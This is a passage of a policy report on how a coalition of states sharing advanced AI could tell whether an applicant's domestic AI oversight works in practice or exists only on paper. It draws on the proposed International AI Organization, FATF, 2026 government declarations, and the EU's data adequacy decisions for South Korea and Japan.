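# Judging whether another state's AI oversight is real: tests for entry to an AI coalition

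## What a coalition would have to judge

In a joint AI project, several governments build advanced AI together, or share access to it, instead of leaving the work to private companies or to one state. Most such projects so far are only proposals, and they differ a good deal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, with eight allies as fellow founders. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank CFG, takes its name from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It proposes a project that countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area would start with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland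 and Canada. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage prefers a small but growing group of companies and countries that work together on secure chips, data centres and safety research.

The idea moved closer to practical politics in 2026. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and open the technology to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). In September the company called for a US-led coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). On 2 December seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission announced a joint research laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private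 investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over EUR 1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed EUR 800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The seven countries share one AI law, the EU's AI Act, which makes it easier for them to judge one another's oversight than that of a country outside the Union with its own rules.

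Here, the coalition is the group of states that runs or shares such a project, and an applicant is a state that asks to join it or wants its recognition. Members should care how an applicant governs AI at home mostly because they would be sharing models and know-how with it. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy can run it, strip out its safeguards or train it further. Know-how spreads even more easily. If the applicant joined, its citizens could misuse a shared model, a third country could steal the model from a badly guarded data centre, or a local company could use what it learned to build a stronger one that no one checks. The other members have no police in the applicant's territory, so the coalition's safety would depend on how well the applicant's government prevents these things. Forethought has similar worries about states outside its project,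 which might steal weights or cut corners on safety to keep up, and it concedes that more participants could make information security harder.

Little of this has been worked out, even in Forethought's draft treaty, which is more concrete than most. Members would train no model above 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run) without the organisation's approval, and would accept oversight to confirm that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Excluding a state that is willing to pay and to follow the rules would take two thirds of the votes, but the draft gives no method for finding out whether the state would keep its promise. Forethought chose founders that already share intelligence (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), rather than choosing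 them for the quality of their AI oversight.

The oversight of training runs in that draft is direct verification, in which the coalition itself checks developers, data centres or materials. The coalition could instead rely on the applicant's own government to check them, which is roughly the approach in the proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states. This is cheaper and less intrusive, but it is only as good as the state's domestic AI oversight regime. No coalition has yet assessed such a regime for this purpose.

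### Law, regulator, safety framework

A domestic AI oversight regime consists of laws, a regulator that applies them, and the duties the laws place on developers, above all the duty to have and follow a safety framework. Each can exist only on paper.

Suppose an applicant's statute requires every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, which legislators often define by training compute) to report serious incidents. If the statute provides no fine or order for a missed report, the duty is in effect voluntary. Legislators can also make the law ineffective less visibly, by setting the compute threshold just above the largest model that any local company has trained, so that the law is in force but binds nobody.

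A regulator's usual weakness is that it has a mandate and a director but no engineers. Hiring engineers is not enough if the law lets officials request a developer's documents but does not let them test unreleased models, because they will learn only what the developer chose to write down.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing a model for severe risks and for what the developer will do if the model crosses certain thresholds. Oversight of this duty can easily be hollow, because a document is enough to satisfy it. The developer can write the plan, publish it and file a copy without any official ever comparing it with the tests the developer ran, or checking whether the thresholds are so vague that no result could cross them. This duty depends on the rest of the regime more than any other duty does. Without a regulator that has the skill and legal power to look inside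 the company, a government can't tell whether a framework is serious, and neither can a coalition that relies on that government.

### Why states copy the look of oversight

Paper adoption means passing laws and creating bodies that match a standard without applying them. It need not start with a plan to cheat. The best-known account of how it happens is *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012), a development economics paper that examines why decades of foreign-funded reform had left many governments barely more able to do their work. Part of its explanation is "isomorphic mimicry", a term taken from the sociology of organisations. A government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and this hides the fact that its own do not work, much as a harmless snake may have the coloured bands of a venomous one.

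A ministry or agency needs legitimacy to keep its budget and staff. It can gain legitimacy by showing results or by pointing out that it is set up like a successful agency abroad. Results are slow and hard for outsiders to see, while an organisation chart is quick to produce and anyone can read it. When the people who hand out money or approval reward the chart, copying becomes the sensible strategy, even for a well-meaning official. Staff in an agency that keeps its funding by copying gain nothing from doing the job well, so they tend to settle for following procedure. Pritchett and colleagues put much of the blame on outsiders. Donors paid for new laws and training courses because they could report them at the end of the year.

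Membership of an AI coalition would be worth more than most aid projects, and every applicant could see from a published list of entry requirements exactly which laws to copy.

Uganda shows how wide the gap between law and enforcement can be. Global Integrity, an organisation that rated countries' safeguards against corruption, scored the two separately. Its writer Norah Mallaney reported that Uganda's laws had earned 99.6 points out of 100, the best result the organisation had ever recorded, while enforcement was very weak and below the global median. Officials typically did not collect the asset disclosures of parties and politicians, and rarely audited the ones they had. In the later scorecard of Global Integrity (2011), Uganda got 98 for its legal framework and 51 for implementation. An assessor who read only the overall score of 72, labelled "moderate", would have missed this gap.

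It is harder to establish whether Ugandan governments wrote the laws for show. Global Integrity said only that they "may" have adjusted the law to look impeccable. Mallaney saw smaller gaps in several other countries that receive aid, which fits the theory. Rwanda fits less well, because it still had a gap of twenty points in 2009 even though, by Global Integrity's account, it depended less directly on aid.

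The theory also doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because Pritchett and colleagues wrote about states that lack the capability to carry out their own laws, and the likely early applicants to an AI coalition are richer and better run. Pritchett and colleagues thought this lack of capability lasts. They calculated how long each country would need to reach Singapore's level if it kept up its pace since independence, and the average for the fifteen weakest states was 672 years. This is worth little as a forecast, since it extends a rough index along a straight line, but it is some reason not to admit a state on the promise that practice will soon catch up with the law. If an early applicant's oversight turned out to be hollow, I'd expect the cause more often to be that its government didn't want to slow down its leading AI company than that it was unable to supervise it.

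The paper's second warning is about how the coalition itself treats weaker applicants. Outsiders who demand a complete modern system at once can overload a young institution, which then fails or starts pretending to do its job. The paper calls this "premature load bearing". It could plausibly happen to a small state that has to copy another country's entire AI law to join and has only a handful of officials to apply it.

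### Four kinds of evidence

An assessor can check whether a state's AI oversight is real by examining its laws, the capacity of its institutions, its records of enforcement and results, and the findings of the assessor's own tests.

Legal texts are the easiest evidence to check. Anyone can read them, and if no statute gives the regulator access to models, the regulator has no right of access. One of the first items on the Ugandan scorecard is whether citizens have a legal right to form groups that fight corruption, and the scorer could answer from Article 29(e) of the constitution. But an assessor who checks only the law can pass a country that doesn't put it into practice, as the Ugandan case shows. The opposite mistake, failing a country whose oversight works but takes a different form, gets less attention. Pritchett and colleagues point out that Dutch pupils do about as well as the average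 for rich countries or slightly better, although the Dutch state mostly pays for schools of the family's choosing where other states run the schools themselves. An assessor with a checklist might similarly fail a country that has no AI act but supervises developers well under older laws.

Capacity means staff, money, equipment and powers. It is harder to fake than a statute because the state must fund it every year, but it can sit idle. After the violence of the early 2000s, foreign donors helped the Solomon Islands build a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Pritchett and colleagues report that the courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited. In Mozambique, the government brought in new budget laws and an advanced information system, and ranked behind only South Africa and Mauritius in Africa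 on the donors' scale for public finance. On that scale, measures of formal change averaged a B and measures of implementation a C. Ministry officials complained that the system required management skills they did not have, and that no one had asked them what they needed. Similarly, an AI regulator with a large testing cluster would impress visitors even if it had no one to run the cluster.

Enforcement records, such as inspections, orders, fines and models that a developer held back because the regulator objected, are more direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. A year without fines may mean that developers obeyed or that the regulator wasn't enforcing the rules. The applicant's own government also compiles most of these records, and it has an interest in the verdict. Even accurate figures can measure the wrong thing. In 1996 a team under the economist Jean Drèze found 48% of teachers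 absent in the rural areas of India it surveyed. In 2001 India launched a national programme to improve its primary schools, with more money, more teachers and better buildings. Enrolment rose and many observers judged the programme a success, but when researchers returned to the field in 2008, the preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48%.

Judging oversight by its results is particularly hard for AI. Teachers are absent or present every day, so a few hundred school visits are enough to show how often they turn up. The disasters that frontier AI rules are supposed to prevent should be very rare under a good regime, and over a few years they may well not happen under a bad one either, so a clean record is little help in telling the two apart.

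The remaining option is for the assessor to run its own tests. The Indian figures show the value of doing so, since only the researchers who went to the schools found out what had not changed. For AI, an assessor could, for instance, choose a model that the applicant's regulator has already reviewed, test it independently, and compare the findings. This would test the regulator as well as the developer. But tests are expensive and need the host's consent, a host given notice can prepare, and the findings hold only for the models tested and the dates of the visit. Assessors also can't test a model they don't know exists.

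Pritchett and colleagues had some hope for "Cash on Delivery", an aid scheme from Birdsall and Savedoff that centres on this last kind of evidence. Donor and government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once a third party has verified progress, so copying someone else's institutions earns nothing. A coalition might do something similar with access, opening it in stages as an applicant's regime passes tests. CFG's proposal already has tiers of membership, so that the project can widen while protecting sensitive technology. The difficulty is setting the target, because donors can count children who read, but there is no agreed measure of how well a country oversees frontier AI.

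### Where states already judge each other

States have faced similar problems in other fields, and the next part of this report examines six cases. The EU decides whether foreign countries protect personal data well enough, and its court has defined how closely that protection must match the EU's own. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, grades a country's laws and its results separately, and its grey list shows the possible consequences of a bad grade. In aviation, assessors examine the foreign regulator and leave it to oversee the airlines. Under the AUKUS defence pact, the US had to decide whether Australia and the UK controlled military technology as strictly as it did. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU before they had finished their judicial reforms, so they show what leverage remains after entry. Iraq before 1991 is a case of failure,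 because nuclear inspectors checked what the government had declared while it ran a secret weapons programme.

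## The proposal to certify states instead of companies

A coalition that relies on an applicant's own regulator needs a way to check that regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body to do this. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for AI firms, data centres and national regulators, and would certify the jurisdictions that meet them. Each country's own authorities would oversee companies and individual AI projects. The design borrows from bodies that already audit states, including FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that checks how well each country oversees its airlines.

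To get a certificate, a state would have to show that its statutes contain the international standards and that it can enforce them reliably. Trager and colleagues expect that the IAIO would also assess outcomes, much as FATF uses 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether a country's system against money laundering works. They don't list any outcomes for AI, so an assessor would have fairly clear instructions for checking a state's statutes but much vaguer ones for judging whether those statutes make anyone safer.

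The scheme covers only civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues chose this limit partly because arms control is slow and often fails, and partly because companies were doing most of the frontier work. They cite figures showing that US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022 and the US government about $3 billion. The limit is awkward for a coalition of governments because an IAIO certificate would be evidence of how an applicant supervises its companies, but not of what its army or intelligence services would do with a copy of the coalition's model.

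### Three licences

States could choose any legal mechanism that met the standards, which lowers the risk of denying certification to a country that supervises developers well under older laws. Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system as one example.

A developer would need a licence for any frontier model above a compute threshold, for instance 10^24 FLOP. Before training the model, the developer would tell the regulator its planned training method, data and hardware. The firm or a third party would evaluate the planned system for risks to society, and the regulator would be technically able to check that the training ran on the declared hardware. After release, the regulator would also control access to the model, for example by requiring security measures against copying the weights and against forbidden kinds of further training. The example threshold is a thousandth of the cap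 in Forethought's draft treaty. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. A state that fixed the threshold in a statute and was slow to amend it could therefore remain certified even though its law was outdated.

The company itself would also need a licence if it trained models with more than a certain amount of compute. To get one, it would have to show that its systems were secure, that it followed official guidance on sharing models and that it had obeyed the rules in the past. Trager and colleagues don't list a safety framework among the conditions, although the risk evaluation for each model covers some of what a framework would.

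Data centres above a certain size, for instance 1,000 high-end chips, would need the third licence. Their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects. They would have to account for every high-end chip they bought, protect frontier models against theft, and report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. An operator that broke these rules would face penalties and could lose its licence.

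Because the licences overlap, an assessor could use them to check for hidden training runs. A developer that hid a run from the regulator would still need chips, and the data centre's operator would have its own duty to report the run and could lose its own licence if it didn't. An assessor could compare chip purchases with the accounts of data centres, and those accounts with the list of licensed models. A developer might split a run among several small data centres to stay under the size limit, so Trager and colleagues suggest that the rules consider how close together the chips are and how fast they are connected. As an optional part of their plan, the IAIO would also be able to track who owns AI chips and where they are, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to track nuclear material. A coalition should probably want this more than most of the rest of the plan,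 since chip sellers' records would not depend on the honesty of the government under assessment.

### Trade as the penalty

The IAIO would have no police and could not impose fines. Its certificates would matter because states would make trade depend on them. Participating states would allow imports only of AI products whose supply chains run through certified jurisdictions, and they could refuse to export specialised chips, models or other AI products to uncertified ones. A certificate would be necessary for such exports but would not guarantee them, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons.

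The most unusual part of the proposal is an optional rule that a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and every government would prefer that others bear the burden. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to change the regulations together. Trager, Kreps and Harack's shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes the import ban one of the standards and the export ban a possible second. They think a few major players could start the scheme and draw in others through their trade policies.

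Trager and colleagues admit that the strict version would be harder to launch than one that only asked states to adopt the restrictions. It might also revert to the voluntary version or collapse if a few key markets left. In support of the strict version, they cite some parts of maritime regulation, where a similar requirement has worked well, and research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects.

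Automatic penalties could also make assessors timid. If withdrawing a certificate from a large economy obliged every other certified state to stop buying its AI products, members would have strong reasons to overlook a weak regulator there. A coalition could limit this problem by using several smaller penalties instead of a single large one, such as a pause in access to the newest model.

Trager and colleagues argue that excluding uncertified states from trade is compatible with world trade law, which lets governments act to protect safety and essential security. However, measures taken on safety grounds must not discriminate arbitrarily, so a coalition has reason to publish its tests and apply them to friendly states as well. A state that fails an unstated standard has a better case for calling its exclusion arbitrary.

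### Monitoring as a service

Trager and colleagues assume that large industrial states such as the US and China will build capable regulators, and that many smaller or poorer states can't. The IAIO would offer to monitor firms directly if the state where they operate requested it. Its staff would do the technical work, and the home state would impose any legal penalties. This would spare the state the cost of founding an agency and keeping up with new standards, and it might make the state cheaper to certify. Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company and said a notice from the owner of the house might be less credible.

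A service of this kind would help with the overloading of young institutions that Pritchett and colleagues warned about, because a small applicant would not need to assemble a team of AI evaluators before joining. It would still need a court or ministry willing to act on a bad report, and Trager and colleagues make a credible link to state enforcement a condition of full compliance. A coalition that admitted a state on these terms would verify the technical part directly and rely on the state only for the penalties.

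A leading state could go further and make such monitoring, whether by the IAIO or by the state itself, a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues mention this option but expect it to be controversial, since one country would be applying its rules on another's territory. The requirement might also make the IAIO's own certificate less valuable.

### Secrets and rival powers

The main concern in the proposal is what inspectors might learn. Evaluating a frontier model can require access to its internals and training environment, and anyone with that access may pick up algorithms and data techniques that are very valuable to competitors. Hackers could also steal any records the organisation kept. States with weaker AI industries might join partly to gain such knowledge, as some states are believed to have done through the IAEA.

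A main reason to certify states instead of firms is to protect firms' secrets. The national regulator would see the secrets and pass on only what the IAIO needs. Some risk of leaks would remain because the people who write standards need technical knowledge too. To set a compute threshold well, for instance, they should know how efficient the best algorithms have become, but a company that had found a way to train ten times more efficiently would not want to tell them. Other standards, such as tests of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, need no such secrets.

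For the remaining cases, Trager and colleagues look to how the IAEA began handling intelligence from member states after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited access to a few people and let governments brief the director general in private. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why, although other states might be slower to follow it. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

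The firewall makes it much harder to tell real oversight from paper adoption. It keeps the IAIO out of the companies, so most of what the IAIO knows about them would come from the regulator it is judging. A regulator that never looked inside a developer could file much the same report as one that looked carefully and found nothing. Chip records would help somewhat, but they would not show whether anyone had tested a model properly.

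The other worry is rivalry between the great powers. The states with nuclear weapons all want to keep others from getting them, which makes the IAEA easier to govern. In AI, some powerful states might see monitoring as a chance to learn what their rivals' companies can do, and the rivals would resist. Trager and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, and suggest an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership as alternatives. The IAIO's board could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. The division was visible in June 2026, when China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation while the G7 discussed who should have access to American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

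A club of aligned countries would avoid much of this. Its members would share information more readily, trust one another's judgement when they could not share it, and get started sooner. Trager and colleagues think the drawback is that a club would have less legitimacy, so states outside it would be less willing to follow its standards. They think a club with stricter rules could exist alongside a global system. The coalition is such a club, so it could use the IAIO's method of assessment without waiting for China and the US to agree on a common inspector.

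### Whether exclusion would hurt

FATF's power comes largely from its listings, which can reduce the money flowing into a country and damage its economy. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar recommends FATF as a template for the G7's AI initiative, the Hiroshima process, but points out that this power does not easily carry over. A list of states with poor AI oversight would have no comparable effect by itself, because AI has no equivalent of the world's banks, which react to a FATF listing without waiting for a treaty.

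As a partial answer, Shankar proposes limiting access to advanced AI systems, or to the cloud computing behind them, in countries where their use seems risky. The G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. Trager and colleagues would use the trade restrictions to create the missing penalty by law. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Withholding models and chips would also have less effect on a state that makes its own, and anyone can download openly published models.

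The US has since shown that cutting off access is possible. In June 2026 the government barred all non-Americans, at home or abroad, from two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the order cited an unspecified national security concern and that Anthropic took the models offline for all customers to comply. So a penalty like the one Shankar proposes can take effect within days. But this ban was based on nationality rather than on how well any country oversaw AI. It also made allies want to depend less on the US. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke of the need to "build out and diversify". If a coalition cut off access often or unpredictably, its members would probably build their own models, which would weaken the threat.

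Trager and colleagues defend their approach by citing the record of the existing regimes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence for their approach. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, regardless of audits. The FATF figure measures technical compliance, which would also rise if governments merely passed the right laws, and Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

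### What governments said in 2026

Governments came close to the subject three times in 2026, but as far as is publicly known, they produced no criteria for judging a state's AI oversight.

The G7 talks on "trusted partners" grew out of the June ban. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, learned from diplomats that the leaders had discussed letting a limited number of partners use the restricted American models. Delegates raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner at Évian-les-Bains in France. One source said that partners could be countries or companies, so the talks had not settled whether the US would judge governments or firms. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) that the leaders'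 joint statement promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and noted that the G7 has no formal powers. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the US had ended the restrictions after a review by the Commerce Department. This removed the reason for the scheme, and it is unclear whether governments worked on the idea after that.

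In September a different and wider group published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The copy on the Finnish president's website, dated 21 September, is signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries when the Dutch government released the text a day later, and noted that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing.

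The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This request is the closest to the IAIO, but the signatories do not specify whether the institution would verify companies or states, or what a state would have to show. The Call seems to have had no direct follow-up by early December, except that the Paris Declaration mentions it as part of its groundwork.

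Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). France, Japan and the UK joined after being absent from the September list, but the US, China and India again did not sign.

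The declaration is more explicit than the Call about national oversight. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities are to supervise compliance, and competent outsiders are to carry out independent evaluations. This is close to the idea behind the IAIO, which also relies on national regulators to supervise. But no one defined a competent authority, and a regulator that "recognised" whatever standard its leading company already followed would arguably satisfy the wording. Developers separately made weaker promises. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices.

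Two drier commitments might be more useful to an assessor. The signatories agreed to set up a shared public repository and publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, anyone could compare what different countries' evaluators found about similar models, and a regulator whose reports were always thin would stand out. They also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a regulator's checks are a formality.

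The signatories set no dates for any of this and agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had complained that the text lacked teeth. By 5 December the declaration was less than four weeks old, so it was too early to judge whether the signatories would keep their promises.

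## EU data protection adequacy decisions

The EU restricts the export of personal data because companies could otherwise avoid European privacy rules by moving their customers' records abroad. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the restriction for a particular country by adopting an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there as freely as within the EU. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers on the adoption of the adequacy decision* (2021), Argentina, Colombia, Israel, Switzerland and other countries accept the EU's list of approved countries for their own rules on data exports.

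The European Commission has made adequacy decisions since 2000. For each one, it has to judge a foreign state's statutes, the regulator that applies them and the conduct of the state's own agencies, which is close to what a coalition would have to judge for AI. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of the Commission's general decisions on the United States, and a challenge to the third is pending.

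### What the Commission has to weigh

Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main privacy law, requires the Commission to consider three things about a country. The first is its legal order, including the rule of law, human rights, privacy statutes, the rules on national security and on officials' access to data, and people's means of enforcing their rights. The second is the "existence and effective functioning" of at least one independent supervisory authority with adequate enforcement powers. The third is the country's international commitments, especially data protection treaties.

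An adequacy assessment covers state access to data because a foreign company may follow every privacy rule and still have to hand over its files when an intelligence service asks. The Commission must therefore examine the security services as well as companies. This makes the assessment broader than the certificate of the proposed International AI Organization, which would cover only civilian AI.

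The standard for adequacy is essential equivalence, which the Court of Justice set out in 2015. The foreign country's level of protection must be in substance the same as the EU's, but the country may reach it by different means if those prove effective in practice. A country therefore does not fail merely because it lacks a particular kind of statute. The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2021) on South Korea applies the test to the foreign system as a whole, including its "effective implementation, supervision and enforcement".

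Essential equivalence, however, requires a detailed domestic standard. The Commission compares foreign law with the GDPR and a long line of court judgments. An AI coalition whose members had different rules, or none, would have to agree on a common standard before it could judge whether an applicant's regime was equivalent.

### The regulators' checklist

The Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (2018) turns Article 45 into a checklist. The Working Party was the joint body of the EU's national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it later that year.

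The checklist starts with nine principles that the foreign law must contain. It must define basic concepts such as personal data, and companies must have a lawful ground for using data. They may use it only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, and must keep it accurate, secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They must also tell people what they do with their data and let them see and correct it. Lastly, they may pass the data on to another country only if the recipient also has to protect it. A coalition would want an equivalent of this last principle, because an applicant that guarded a shared model well could still pass it to a state that didn't. The checklist also has rules for sensitive data, direct marketing and automated decisions.

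The section on enforcement is more useful for designing an AI test. It requires a supervisor that takes no instructions and can open investigations on its own initiative. It also has assessors consider the supervisor's staff and budget. Companies must be able to show the supervisor that they comply, for instance through impact assessments and records of what they do with data. Individuals must have quick, affordable remedies, including compensation. For surveillance, the Working Party added four guarantees: clear rules, necessity and proportionality, independent oversight, and effective remedies.

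The Working Party stressed that data protection rules are effective only if people follow them in practice, and it left the Commission to verify this regularly, with little guidance on how. The checklist calls for "a good level of compliance" and mentions dissuasive sanctions and checks by authorities or auditors, but it does not specify a minimum number of staff, a sample of companies to inspect or a measure of good compliance. Two assessors could probably agree on whether a law limits how long companies keep data, but they could easily disagree on whether companies obey it. FATF tries to deal with this by grading results separately from laws, while an adequacy decision gives a single verdict on both.

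### From talks to a decision

The Commission and the foreign government first hold talks, largely in private. The Commission compares the two legal systems, and where it finds a gap, the country can change its law or add special rules for European data. Once the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a draft decision.

The EDPB then gives an opinion on the draft. The Working Party wanted the regulators to receive all relevant documents, including correspondence with the foreign government, to make their own assessment. The regulators can propose changes, but the opinion does not bind the Commission. A committee of member state representatives votes next, by a qualified majority of at least 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. After a favourable vote, the Commission adopts the decision.

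*Commission Endorses Adequacy Decision for South Korea* (Wahl 2021) dates the start of this formal stage to 16 June 2021. The EDPB delivered its opinion in September, and the Commission adopted the decision on 17 December. The formal stage took six months, after talks that had started in 2017, so most of the assessment was over before anyone outside the talks could read a draft.

The Commission must keep monitoring the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary under Article 45, then consult the country about fixing the problem. Repeal is not retroactive, and companies can still send data under other legal tools, such as Commission-approved standard contracts. The penalty is therefore milder than the automatic trade bans in the proposal for an International AI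 Organization, and should be easier to impose. Even so, as far as is publicly known, the Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision on its own initiative because a country's protection had become too weak.

### How South Korea changed its regulator

South Korea had a strict privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011, and started preparing its case for adequacy in 2015. The obstacle was the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). Meyer, in *South Korea's EU adequacy decision rests on new legislative proposals*, described it as supposedly independent but without enforcement powers of its own. Those powers belonged to the interior ministry, which was part of the government. Someone who checked separately for an independent authority and for enforcement powers could have passed Korea on both.

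Korea first tried to avoid the problem by narrowing its request to data covered by another statute, the Network Act. That act applied to communications and most big companies' online business, and its regulator had both independence and powers. But when the European Commission asked about its scope, the Korean authorities confirmed that it would cover only a limited part of the data arriving from Europe. BIIA's *A New Framework for Transfers of Personal Data* recounts that two rounds of talks ended without a finding of adequacy. The National Assembly then amended the data protection laws in January 2020, and from August the PIPC had its own investigative and enforcement powers. The Commission called this a major step in the talks.

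South Korea is one of the clearer cases of an outside assessor getting a state to change a regulator's powers as well as its laws. The EU's refusal to grant adequacy was probably not the only cause, since Korean companies wanted the same amendments so that they could use pseudonymised data more freely. But the Commission withheld adequacy from a valuable trading partner for several years, and it had the most influence before it granted that status.

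Korea also accepted extra safeguards in a binding notification from the PIPC. Among other things, companies had to tell Europeans when they received their data from someone else, and had to protect data they passed on to other countries. As evidence that such a notification would have real force, the European Commission cited cases in which Korean courts had held companies liable for breaking earlier ones, including a 2018 Supreme Court order to pay compensation.

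For some other findings, the Commission had no practice to cite. No Korean court had ruled on whether foreigners have a constitutional right to privacy, so the Commission inferred that they do from the constitution's wording and from more general rulings. It also relied partly on official assurances from the Korean government for its findings on surveillance. Someone assessing another state's AI oversight would often be in this position, because most AI laws are too recent to have produced much case law.

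The decision's limits match the regulator's reach. It excludes personal credit information held by banks and other firms under Korea's financial regulator, though the Commission said it could consider adding this information if the PIPC took over its supervision. It also excludes missionary work by religious organisations and the selection of candidates by political parties. A coalition could set similar limits, for example by recognising a state's oversight of commercial developers but not of its military laboratories.

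### Japan's supplementary rules

Japan obtained its adequacy decision in January 2019 by an easier route. It kept its general privacy law and adopted supplementary rules that applied only to data from the EU. These widened the definition of sensitive data to include, for example, sexual orientation and trade union membership, and tightened the conditions for sending data on to a third country. The rules bind Japanese companies, and Japan's data protection authority and courts can enforce them.

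A government can adopt rules of this kind much faster than it can reform a statute, but they protect foreigners better than its own citizens. An applicant to the AI coalition that did the same would apply strict security and testing rules to models it received from the coalition and weaker ones to models its own companies built. That might be enough to prevent theft, but oversight of the domestic models would remain as weak as before.

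Special rules can later become general ones. By 2026, for example, the Korean legislature had added the special rules on onward transfers and pseudonymised data to the general statute, along with part of the rule on the regulator's corrective powers. These provisions now protect everyone's data.

### What the Korean review checked

The Commission examines practice after a decision is in force, as it did in its first review of Korea. For its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), it collected information from the Korean authorities, interested parties and public sources, and held a review meeting on 17 October 2025 with the PIPC and Korea's internet security agency. Four EDPB representatives took part on the European side.

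The enforcement record was fairly good. The PIPC had fined Google and Meta for collecting data illegally, investigated data transfers abroad by companies such as DeepSeek and AliExpress, and imposed sanctions under the new rules on transfers and pseudonymised data. Fines on large foreign companies are good evidence that a regulator has powers and uses them, but weaker evidence that it would act as firmly against a favoured domestic company.

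The Commission concluded that protection remained adequate, but it considered random checks important for detecting companies' violations of the supplementary rules and encouraged the PIPC to carry them out. The recommendation is striking because it came four and a half years after the decision and concerned the rules Korea had added to bring its system up to the European standard. Without random checks, the Commission had to judge compliance largely from complaints, investigations and what the authorities told it.

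The review was also late. The Commission had promised it for December 2024, three years after adoption, but published its report on 23 July 2026. It then proposed reviews every four years, and the EDPB agreed in November 2026. That interval may be reasonable for a privacy regime that has been improving, but it would be far too long for AI, where a regulator's testing methods could be out of date within months.

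### Why the Court struck down two decisions on the US

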